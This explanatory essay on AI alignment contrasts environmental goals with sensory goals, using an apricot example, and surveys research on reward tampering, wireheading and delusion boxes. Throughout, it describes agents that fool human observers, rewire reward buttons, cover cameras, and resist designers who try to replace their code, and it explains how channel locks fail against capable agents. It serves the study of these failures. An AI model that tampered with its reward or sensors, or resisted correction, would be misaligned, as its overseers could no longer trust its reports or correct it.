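# Defining an AI agent's goal by a variable in the world instead of by its sense data

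## Goals about the world and signals about the world

An AI agent is a system that takes in data from its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Its designers usually intend those actions to bring about some state of the world, but the agent receives only *sense data*, which here means all its input, including any reward signal that scores its behaviour. A goal about the world is an *environmental goal*, and a goal about the sense data alone is a *sensory goal*. How to give such an agent an environmental goal is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

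The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky works with a small example in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia. We want one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera that faces the room, and it receives a reward whenever a human observer presses a button, which the observer does on seeing an apricot on the plate. The reward therefore sits at the end of a chain:

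apricot on plate → what the observer sees → the observer's judgement → button press → signal in the wire → reward input

As long as the button is pressed exactly when there is an apricot on a plate, learning to obtain reward is equivalent to learning to put apricots on plates. A more capable agent can obtain reward in other ways. It can fool the observer with a cheap fake apricot, so that the observer sincerely presses the button and the rest of the system works as designed, but there is no apricot. It can take control of the button, perhaps with a small robot that presses it, so that the observer's opinion no longer matters. It can change how the button affects the input, say by rewiring the circuit so that an unpressed button registers as pressed. Or it can take control of the reward input and write the value directly.

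Nothing has malfunctioned in any of these cases. The designers intended only one way of causing the reward to be effective, but the apparatus they built allowed at least five. The agent was at first too weak to use the others.

### Histories, utility functions and world models

Formal models usually describe an agent and its environment as a loop. In the notation of *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), the agent sends an action $a_t$ to its environment at each time step $t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. For the apricot agent, $a_t$ is a motor command and $o_t$ is a video frame together with a reward of 0 or 1. The *history* $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$ is the full record so far. The latest frame is often not enough to act on, because it may show only a napkin when an earlier frame showed the apricot going under it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*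 (2026) adds that in an unfamiliar environment the history helps even when the whole physical state is visible, because past transitions are evidence of how the environment works.

A *utility function* $u$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action that leads to the highest expected total. The value of a history is

$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

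where $|h|$ is the length of the history, $w$ weights utility according to how far off it is, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent gives to observation $o$ after taking action $a$. In words: take the utility of the history as it stands, then add the value of the best next action, averaged over the observations that might follow it. A reinforcement learner, meaning an agent that maximises reward, is the special case in which $u(h)$ is simply the latest reward.

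The symbols in that special case stand only for actions, observations and probabilities of observations, so none of them represents the apricot. A real apricot can therefore raise a plan's value only by making a rewarding observation more likely, and a robot pressing the button also makes that observation more likely.

The apricot's presence on the plate is a *latent variable*, which the agent does not observe directly and has to infer from effects such as pixels and presses. A *world model* is the agent's internal representation of such variables and of how they change. It lets the agent keep track of an apricot under a napkin. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness remains one of his motives although he does not observe it. An agent can therefore, in principle, care about a latent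 variable.

But a good world model also makes the apparatus easier to exploit. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that an agent that plans with a model needs a more accurate model for longer plans, because errors compound. An agent that can plan a trip to buy apricots can presumably also model the observer, the button and the wire.

### What a causal graph can rule out

The chain from apricot to reward input is a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Including the agent adds arrows from its action to whatever it can change. A weak agent has one useful arrow, from its action to the apricot, while a stronger agent also has arrows to the observer's view, the button, the wire and the reward input. The set of changes an agent can make at a given time is its *range of action*.

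A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses such paths to analyse what an agent has reason to do. Under its definition, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. A variable can therefore be the object of an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Both the apricot and the button lie on such a path.

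One variable can influence another only if the graph has a path from the first to the second. Even then it might not, because a variable may not depend on all of its possible causes. The graph can therefore be used to prove that an agent has no instrumental goal to press the button, but not to prove that it has one. A designer who wants to guarantee that the goal is absent looks for arrows to remove.

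An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of waiting for its usual causes to set it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, but carrying an umbrella does not cause rain. Similarly, a button press accompanied an apricot in every past case, but pressing the button does not change what is on the plate.

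### Two goals that fit the same record

A sensory goal is a function of sense data alone, such as "the reward input is 1" or "the camera shows an apricot". An environmental goal is a function of variables in the world, whether or not the agent observes them. The *intended variable* is the feature of the world that the designers want the agent to affect, here the apricot on the plate.

Arbital describes a toy problem, untested when the entry appeared, in which a goal about the world and a goal about reward agree perfectly at first but later differ. Latent variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent sees a complicated percept $S$ (the camera) and a simple one $R$ (the reward). In an initial phase, the designers clip every number in the agent's action to a narrow range, such as 0 to 0.5. Under that limit, only $E_1, \ldots,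 E_m$ vary. The remaining variables, one of which might represent a robot pressing the button, stay at zero, and while they do, $R = E_1$. Once the designers remove the limit, some non-zero settings of the remaining variables produce reward without an apricot, and more easily than apricots do.

During the initial phase, an agent would take the same actions and earn the same score whether its goal was "make $R$ equal 1" or "make $E_1$ equal 1". More data of the same sort would not distinguish the two goals. Arbital expects an agent trained by ordinary methods to learn to produce apricots in the initial phase and switch to the easier interventions later.

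Taylor and colleagues (2016) make the same point using the example of a sandwich. The designers train a system on readings from a camera and a scale, plus a human who presses a button when there is food in the room. Suppose the system can produce an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich from the camera's and the human's positions. The training data do not distinguish making that object from providing lunch. Designers could add sensors that are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would work for very capable systems. They want a system that would rate the plan "fool all sensors at once" low even if it could find one.

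An agent whose goal is defined by a variable in the world would still depend on its sensors, but it would treat sense data as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. If its goal is to have a real apricot on the plate, taping a photograph of one over its camera lens doesn't help, and it prevents the agent from checking the plate.

The term "environmental goals" comes from Taylor and colleagues, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* also uses it. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky draws much the same contrast between "causal goal concepts" and "sensory goal concepts". He points out that an agent with a sensory concept of a fruit might carry out its task by holding a picture of one in front of its webcam.

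*Indirect normativity* also avoids writing the goal out in full, but it is a different idea. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made an early attempt at a precise version. Indirect normativity is a procedure for finding out what is worth wanting, whereas someone who wants an apricot on a plate already knows what they want and has to get the agent's goal to refer to it. A page on the discussion site LessWrong about identifying goal concepts accordingly limits the aim to communicating one local concept, enough to carry out one task. Indirect normativity still faces the problem of reference, because a goal that mentions what certain humans would judge has to pick out those humans in the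 world. *Embedded Agency* lists this among the unsolved problems.

### Tampering with the report, tampering with the goal

An agent that can interfere with its surroundings can interfere with the *reporting channel*, which is the causal route from the intended variable to the agent's sense data. It can also interfere with the *goal-specifying process*, which is whatever determines the goal the agent pursues, whether that is labels, feedback or a written reward function.

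Everitt and colleagues build one small gridworld for the goal-specifying process and another for the reporting channel. In both, an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. In the first, the reward function has one parameter for rocks and one for diamonds, and the agent can flip either between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. A plain reward maximiser does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. In the second, the reward function stays fixed and counts the diamonds in the agent's most recent observation of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations and then stand where the goal area is in view. Their hypothetical cases outside the gridworlds include an agent that designs its own wireless update to replace its reward function, and a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination,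 and stops driving.

The Camera Dropbox gridworld in *MONA* (2025) has a simpler reporting channel, a camera that ends the episode when it detects a block going into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. If it first uses one block to obstruct the camera's view, the episode continues after a block goes in, and the agent can collect more than one reward.

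The apricot button can belong to either category. If the agent maximises reward, a press indicates that there is an apricot on the plate now. If the designers use presses as labels to teach the agent what it should want, the same press helps to specify the goal. The distinction matters for any remedy because an agent that pursues the apricot itself has no reason to fake a press, but one whose goal is "whatever the observer's labels pick out" may still have reason to alter the labels.

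*Reward tampering* covers improper influence on either. The older word *wireheading* means obtaining reward by controlling the reward mechanism instead of doing the task, but its scope isn't settled. *Embedded Agency* applies it to an agent that takes over its programmers' reward button, while *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves it for rewriting the source code of the reward function.

The definition needs the word "improper" because an agent that turns its head also changes what its camera reports, and nobody objects to that. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as input tampering only if it pushes the relation between the task-relevant feature and the input outside its intended range. They define the relation, loosely, by how the input would respond to an intervention on the feature. Putting a plastic apricot on the plate seems to count as tampering by this test, since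 adding or removing a real apricot may then no longer change what the observer reports. But the intended range is a fact about the designers, so studying the physics of the room will not reveal it.

An agent can game a badly written reward function without tampering. Suppose the designers reward the agent each time it places an apricot on a plate, and it spends all afternoon putting the same apricot on the plate and taking it off again. Every report is accurate, and the reward function is exactly as written. Everitt and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the boundary between gaming and tampering. Their introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering, but a later passage calls input tampering a variety of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function by giving it false input. Under either definition, preventing tampering still leaves designers with the job of specifying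 a good goal, as they acknowledge. An environmental goal can also be badly specified. For example, a rotten apricot would satisfy the goal of having an apricot on the plate.

### What a solution has to do

Arbital assumes for simplicity that the environment has the structure of a causal graph, and it sets two demands. The first, identification, requires a good way to single out $E_1$ during a training phase in which the agent is passive and does not interfere with the designers' signals. The second, persistence, requires the resulting agent to optimise $E_1$ and to keep optimising it after its range of action has grown enough to break the link between $E_1$ and any direct function of its sense data. An agent could meet either demand without the other. It might represent apricots well and still optimise for the button, or it might persistently pursue a latent variable that is the observer's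 belief.

Arbital rules out two easy ways of appearing to succeed. The first is to switch off the agent's learning, which would keep the agent honest but make it useless, so Arbital requires the agent to get better at producing apricots as its range of action widens. The second is to rely on a signal that the agent can never interfere with. An additional channel $Q$ that reports interference with $R$ helps only until the agent can interfere with $Q$. The camera in a test environment has the same problem. If some part of the percept tracks the apricot infallibly, an agent that passes the test may have learned only to optimise that part of the percept, and a sufficiently capable agent could put a television screen in front of the camera.

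Training the agent not to tamper is a more direct approach, and Yudkowsky thought it closer to something researchers could try with existing software. Designers would repeatedly widen the agent's range of actions, at first using $Q$ to mark each fake way of obtaining $R$, then switch $Q$ off and see whether the lesson generalises. He considered this worth trying but ad hoc, because the agent might learn only to avoid one kind of interference that it causes itself. His test case is a stranger who walks in and interferes with the button. A rule against tampering covers only the agent's own conduct, so the agent can obey it while the stranger's presses continue to steer its behaviour. There is more hope that the agent will keep putting apricots on the plate if it has identified the apricot as its goal.

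## Why a goal defined on sense data leads an agent to control its own input

An agent that is able to rewire its own button might still never do so. The argument that a capable agent with a sensory goal would do it has five premises:

1. The agent's utility depends only on its history of inputs.
2. Some action gives those inputs a high-scoring value, whatever the rest of the world is like.
3. The agent can learn that this action exists and what it does.
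4. The action is cheaper than the task, or surer to produce the high-scoring input.
5. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) reduce the argument to a single action. The action $a$ produces a state of the world $s$, and a judge who sees that state issues a true reward $u(s)$, say 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if not. The agent receives $d_s(u(s))$, where the function $d_s$ describes the condition of the agent's sensors and is therefore part of the state. If the sensors work properly, $d_s$ returns the judge's reward unchanged, but if the agent has rigged them to report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the judge decided.

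A reward maximiser and an agent whose utility function applies to the state value the same action differently:

$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $B$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. Suppose that a trip to the shop puts an apricot on the plate with probability 0.9, and that rewiring the button works with probability 0.99. The reward maximiser compares 0.9 with 0.99 and rewires the button. The other agent compares 0.9 with 0, because rewiring never puts an apricot on the plate, and goes to the shop. The two agents can have the same beliefs about buttons and apricots. Everitt and Hutter compare them to people facing the experience machine in Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, which offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the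 machine and the other agent would not.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent does better by manipulating its observations than by working on its task, even over many steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A manipulating action is available in every state and always brings the maximum reward. Task-focused actions, which affect observations only by changing the world, bring at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is less than 1. If the agent discounts each later step by a further factor $\gamma$, manipulating forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can earn more. One task-focused step followed by the best possible future is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. For example, if task-focused actions earn at most 0.9 per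 step, the agent loses at least 0.1 by taking one, however much weight it gives to the future.

The proof is short because its conditions already assume most of the conclusion. A manipulating action that always works, carries no penalty and is always available is an extreme case of one that is easier or more reliable than doing the task. Penalizing manipulation can change an agent's behavior even when doing the task already earns more. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents trained on a door-and-key task mostly failed it once they had a penalty-free action that reset their artificial needs, although solving the task would have earned more. When each use of the action carried a penalty of 0.1, agents solved the task in every run.

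A designer might try to avoid the first premise by making reward information about the goal instead of the goal itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent of this kind, which learns from its observations what it should pursue. If the designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has reason to intervene in the reward.

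The premise that the agent maximises expected utility describes an ideal. Whether training produces anything close to it is a separate, empirical question.

### The delusion box

GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* page traces an early version of the argument to Yudkowsky, who held that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical reinforcement learner. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history and gives more weight to those that shorter programs describe. No computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do with unlimited computation.

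Ring and Orseau gave the argument a formal setting in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), with agents modelled on AIXI. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a *delusion box*, which sits between it and the agent. The box maps observations to observations with a function $d: O \to O$, so when the inner environment produces $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$.

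The agent writes $d$ itself. Each of its actions, $a = (d, a^e)$, consists of a program $d$ for the box and an ordinary action $a^e$ on the inner environment. At the start, $d$ leaves every observation unchanged. For the apricot agent, $a^e$ might be a step towards the shop, while $d$ might be "pass the video through and replace the reward with 1".

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume rather than derive that it has explored enough for $P(DB)$, its probability that the environment contains a delusion box, to be as high as the argument needs. They compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

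### Faking a reward and faking a goal

The *reinforcement-learning agent* has the latest reward as its utility and gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed horizon. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 pays 1 per step if the box exists, so its value per step is more than $P(DB)$. Leaving the box alone is worth less than

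$$P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB))\cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r)$$

The second term on the left is generous to honesty, because it supposes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. The agent is certain to prefer the box once $P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1-\bar r)$, which rearranges to

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it brings 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so an agent that is already doing well has to be more confident that the box exists. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent switches by the time $P(DB)$ passes the threshold, and it may switch earlier. For example, suppose that honest work brings 0.5 whether or not there is a box, and that trying to use a nonexistent box brings no reward. The agent then switches as soon as $P(DB)$ passes 0.5.

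The *goal-seeking agent* receives a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 at every other time, and it can reach the goal only once. The goal is still a function of observations alone, such as "the video shows an apricot arriving on the plate". Utility halves in value with each step of delay. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions the agent needs to bring about the goal without the box. Faking the string is worth more than $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$, and doing the work is worth less than $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

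$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+| - l}$$

If three video frames would satisfy the goal but fetching an apricot takes ten actions, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. The agent would try to use the box even though it thinks the box almost certainly doesn't exist. If faking the input takes as long as the task, the threshold is 1 and the box offers no advantage.

The 0.8% threshold depends heavily on the halving at each step. If the agent discounted each step by only 10%, the threshold for the same three frames and ten actions would be $0.9^7$, about 48%. Steep discounting makes the shortcut attractive, and a more patient goal-seeker would need much better evidence before it gave up on the shop.

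### Prediction and knowledge

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each error a predictor of this type makes eliminates at least half of the remaining candidate environments by weight, so it makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it settles on the true environment $q$, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of $q$. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1024, and all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior weight of 1/8. The agent then makes about ten errors before it finds the true environment, but only about three before it is confident that there is a box. Once more than half of the remaining weight lies on environments with a box, the agent programs the box to emit something predictable, such as a blank screen, so that events in the room no longer cause prediction errors.

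The *knowledge-seeking agent* has the opposite preference. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the combined prior weight of all environments consistent with its history $h$, so it does best when its history rules out as many environments as possible by some distant time. Output that the agent wrote itself reveals nothing about the inner environment, so even perfect use of the box could not bring the remaining weight below 1/8 in the example. Observing the inner environment could bring it down towards 1/1024, so the agent does that instead of using the box to write its own input.

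Ring and Orseau state this result only for an optimal version of the agent, which already knows how the environment will respond to its actions, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it might still try it. The argument also holds only if the box cannot surprise the agent. A box that could emit truly random noise would keep producing unlikely observations, and an agent with this utility function might prefer the noise to the world.

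They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard points out that its utility function and its weighting of the future are very specialised, whereas designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. For example, a knowledge-seeker has no particular reason to put an apricot on a plate, though it might study the apricot.

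### When the agent has something to lose

The agents described so far can't be damaged or switched off, so they risk nothing by using the box. Real tampering can endanger the agent that does it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts experiments in which rats pressed a lever wired to the reward centres of their brains instead of eating, to the point of starvation. An agent that plans ahead would treat starvation as a threat to its future reward.

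Ring and Orseau model this by placing the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. They also define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a special case in which the reinforcement learner's code can change only into a "simpleton" program that repeats one fixed action and makes the box output zero. The box can alter the reward while letting through the rest of the inner environment's output.

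In this case, an optimal reinforcement learner with intact code programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact. The survival agent's utility function is the same, and both agents weight the future in the same way, so they behave identically. In the apricot example, an agent that already gives itself the maximum reward has no further use for apricots, but it has reason to stop its designers from replacing its code.

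The equivalence covers only the optimal agent in this special case. Ring and Orseau think it holds more broadly and that learning agents would approach the same behaviour. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder problem, because using the box replaces the observations that would warn them of danger. A goal-seeker might first find safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also needs to protect its code, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it, because an intact agent may still learn nothing new.

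The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and his co-authors conclude, under two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would outcompete humanity for resources such as energy. Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents for which those assumptions don't hold.

A threat to the agent's code can also stop it from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, even if the action has since become harmless. This agent might never discover a delusion box if finding it required an action that looks dangerous.

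### How much the arguments establish

Hibbard observes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau label most of them "statements" and "arguments". The main gaps are the assumption that exploration makes $P(DB)$ high enough and the step from optimal agents to learning ones. The reinforcement learner's inequality is the most secure part, because it follows by simple algebra if we assume the agent has learned about the box.

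Hibbard notes that the arguments do not depend on AIXI's particular way of assigning probabilities, and that they still apply if the agent models its environment with a single best program instead of a weighted mixture. A better world model does not help while the utility function still takes observations as its input, so Hibbard proposes computing utility from the model instead.

### An agent that still needs to see

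An agent that corrupts its observations can lose information it needs. If the apricot agent covers its lens with a photograph, it can no longer see the door, the observer or the edge of the table. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent therefore has some reason to keep them accurate.

A small calculation shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step from honest work, for a total of 50 over 100 steps. If it tampers with its inputs, it gets 1 per step but can no longer see, and at each step there is a 10% chance that someone notices and ends its rewards for good. Tampering then yields an expected total of only about 10, so the agent does better to leave its inputs alone. If it can reduce the risk to below about 1.6% per step, tampering becomes the better choice. An agent that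 can take more kinds of action has more ways to reduce the risk, such as locking the door before it covers the lens.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent loses its reason to keep the reward function's observations accurate if it receives separate observations of its own. It can then feed false data to the reward function while keeping its own observations accurate. The same is true when reward and information arrive together but the agent can alter one without the other. This is why Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can set its reward to 1 and still observe its environment.

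The agent also stops needing accurate input once it knows enough to finish its plan without seeing. In the gridworld where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, it sees only four tiles at a time, and the fakes move with it. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The fakes block its view, but it can plan the short walk beforehand. The need for accurate input therefore discourages tampering most while the agent is still uncertain about its surroundings and people can still interrupt it.

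### Paying for the whole history

A reward function could take the agent's entire history of actions and observations as input, instead of only the latest observation. The command to reach for the lens could then reduce the reward for the apricot that appears on the screen afterward. Such a goal is not strictly sensory, because its input includes the agent's actions.

Everitt and colleagues show that, in principle, such a reward function can avoid the problem of tampering with inputs. A *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's next action from its history, and a deterministic policy always chooses the same action after the same history. A reward function with access to the whole history can check whether every action so far matches a particular deterministic policy. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designers could reward the agent only for as long as it follows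 that policy. Tampering that departs from the policy would then end the reward. In the gridworld, such a reward function would reward only one route, in which the agent moves up one tile, goes right and stays there.

But to write that reward function, the designers must already know a policy that works. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that programming the policy directly would usually be easier. Designers want to be able to recognise when the task is done and leave the agent to find an efficient way of doing it. In the apricot example, that means accepting unforeseen routes to the shop but rejecting unforeseen tricks.

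A list of forbidden actions doesn't solve this. The designers could give no reward for histories in which the agent touches the camera, but the agent might ask a visitor to move the camera, or order a plastic apricot through the same website that sells real ones. Each command may look harmless. To distinguish such a plan from honest shopping, the reward function needs a good model of the world outside the agent's view, including what the agent's actions caused there. Everitt and colleagues add that in an unknown or unpredictable environment, there may be no policy that reliably does the task unless the observations carry some information about it.

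History-based rewards also offer no general protection against an agent that replaces the reward function. Once the agent has replaced it, the old function no longer determines the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with methods that protect the process that specifies the goal.

### Locks on the channel

Designers could instead try to remove the agent's means of tampering by isolating or encrypting the channel that carries the reward. This can stop a weak agent from tampering. Suppose again that honest work brings 0.5 per step and a failed attempt at tampering brings nothing. An agent that expects tampering to succeed three times in ten does better by fetching apricots. If it learns enough to succeed six times in ten, tampering becomes its best action, even though the designers have changed neither the channel's protection nor the goal.

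A lock also protects only the part of the chain it covers. Encrypting the signal between the button and the agent may prevent forged signals, but it does not help if a plastic apricot fools the observer into pressing the button. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

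## What trained systems pursue once they can reach the signal

Ring and Orseau defined each agent's utility function directly. Designers who train a system choose only the training signal, and the system may end up pursuing something other than that signal.

Arbital's toy problem shows how more than one goal can fit the same signal. The designers in the problem first restrict the agent's actions and later lift the restriction. Suppose an automatic judge checks the camera feed $S$ and sets the reward $R$ to 1 whenever the picture shows an apricot on the plate. $E_1$ is 1 when there is a real apricot on the plate. $E_2$ is 1 when a sticker showing an apricot on the plate covers the lens. The agent needs three steps to put an apricot on the plate and one step to apply the sticker. During training, the designers limit its action $A$ to small movements, so its arm can't reach the lens.

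| Situation | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $S$ shows | $R$ | Possible in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plate | 0 | 0 | empty plate | 0 | yes |
| Apricot on plate | 1 | 0 | apricot | 1 | yes |
| Empty plate, sticker on lens | 0 | 1 | apricot | 1 | no |

The goals "put an apricot on the plate", "make the camera show an apricot" and "make the reward 1" give the same result in the first two rows. Only the third row distinguishes the first goal from the other two, and the situation in that row can't occur while the clamp is on.

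If each step of delay after the first reduces a reward's value by 10%, the apricot is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the sticker is worth 1. An agent that maximises reward therefore switches to the sticker once it can reach the lens and knows what the sticker does. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such an agent.

### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks trained systems usually do not pursue the reward signal itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would also reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task unrewarded. In the apricot example, such an agent would choose the sticker and an empty plate over a real apricot that the judge fails to notice.

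His argument concerns what reward does inside a learning algorithm. A neural network with weights $\theta$ gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ after the history $h$. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms he has in mind, adjusts the weights after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $r$ is the discounted reward that followed and $b$ is a baseline, such as a running average of past rewards. If $r$ is above the baseline, the network becomes more likely to take the same action in similar situations. Reward enters only as a multiplier on the change. It strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and if the agent reached for the fruit because it recognised an apricot, that computation was about apricots.

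On this account, an agent that later discovers what the sticker does has no special reason to use it. If the agent has come to care about apricots, it even has a reason to avoid the sticker, because the reward would train it to apply stickers instead of fetching fruit.

Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal object is the only red thing in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing organisms that pursue it as such.

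Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner doubts that their conditions hold outside small problems. The theorems generally require the algorithm to take account of every state, however remote or dangerous, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He accepts, though, that an agent might press its reward button by accident early in training and learn to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. The clamp in the toy problem does something similar, so his account gives more reason for hope than Arbital's about what happens after the clamp is removed.

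But an accident can also happen later, if training continues after the clamp comes off and the arm happens to press the sticker onto the lens. The baseline is about 0.81, the value of a routine apricot, and pressing the sticker on gives a reward of 1. The difference of 0.19 makes the arm slightly more likely to do it again, and repetition can turn this into a habit even if the agent never represents reward. If Turner's argument is right, the agent is less likely to search for the sticker deliberately, but the argument does little to rule out a habit that starts by chance.

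An agent that is indifferent to reward might still try to control the reward button. Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want this control to prevent training from changing its values.

### The case for expecting reward-seeking

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the environment. He agrees that AIXI maximises reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question prompted by the essay, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The case is clearest for a system that searches through plans and executes the one with the highest predicted reward, because its designers have built the pursuit of reward into the search. Such a system will still miss the sticker if its predictor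 has learned only about apricots.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the observation that rival predictions about an AI's motivations all involve behaviour that reinforcement learning would favour, whether the AI pursues reward, follows a bundle of learned habits or holds some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the model, uses "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours actions believed to lead to some result X. This definition describes how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs and makes no claim about its internal parts.

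Even if several motivations fit the training record equally well, training may be more likely to produce some than others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural candidate because it is a simple goal and needs no extra instrumental reasoning. An agent with an unrelated goal has to work out that scoring well now will serve that goal later, whereas a reward-seeker just tries to score well. Broad training may also favor reward-seeking. If an agent learns to fetch apricots, solve mazes and write sonnets, only the apricot tasks reinforce its apricot habits, but all three kinds of task reinforce finding out what the judge rewards. Turner raises this possibility but replies that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

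He also left open what happens when designers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. His example is a robot that learns to put away trash before it knows about its reward button. A language model has already read about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce reasoning about the grader early on. Turner has since accepted this point. It seems to weaken his prediction for language models but not refute it, because a concept that is available for reinforcement need not become the main goal.

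### Telling a goal from a habit

Designers who find a sticker on the lens cannot tell from that alone why the agent put it there. To find out, they could move the judge to a second camera and tell the agent. An agent that pursues reward would then put the sticker on the second camera, while an agent acting from habit would keep covering the first. An agent that pursues apricots would ignore both lenses.

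*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends causally on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's output. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the model's belief and checking whether its behaviour changes. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and a model that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Most experiments on tampering do not vary what the system believes about its grader, so they show that the system exploits its signal without showing what it is pursuing.

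### What small trained systems do with a shortcut

The simplest way to give a model access to its reward signal is to let it write its own reward. Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In a control condition, the reward was an external score. In an "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

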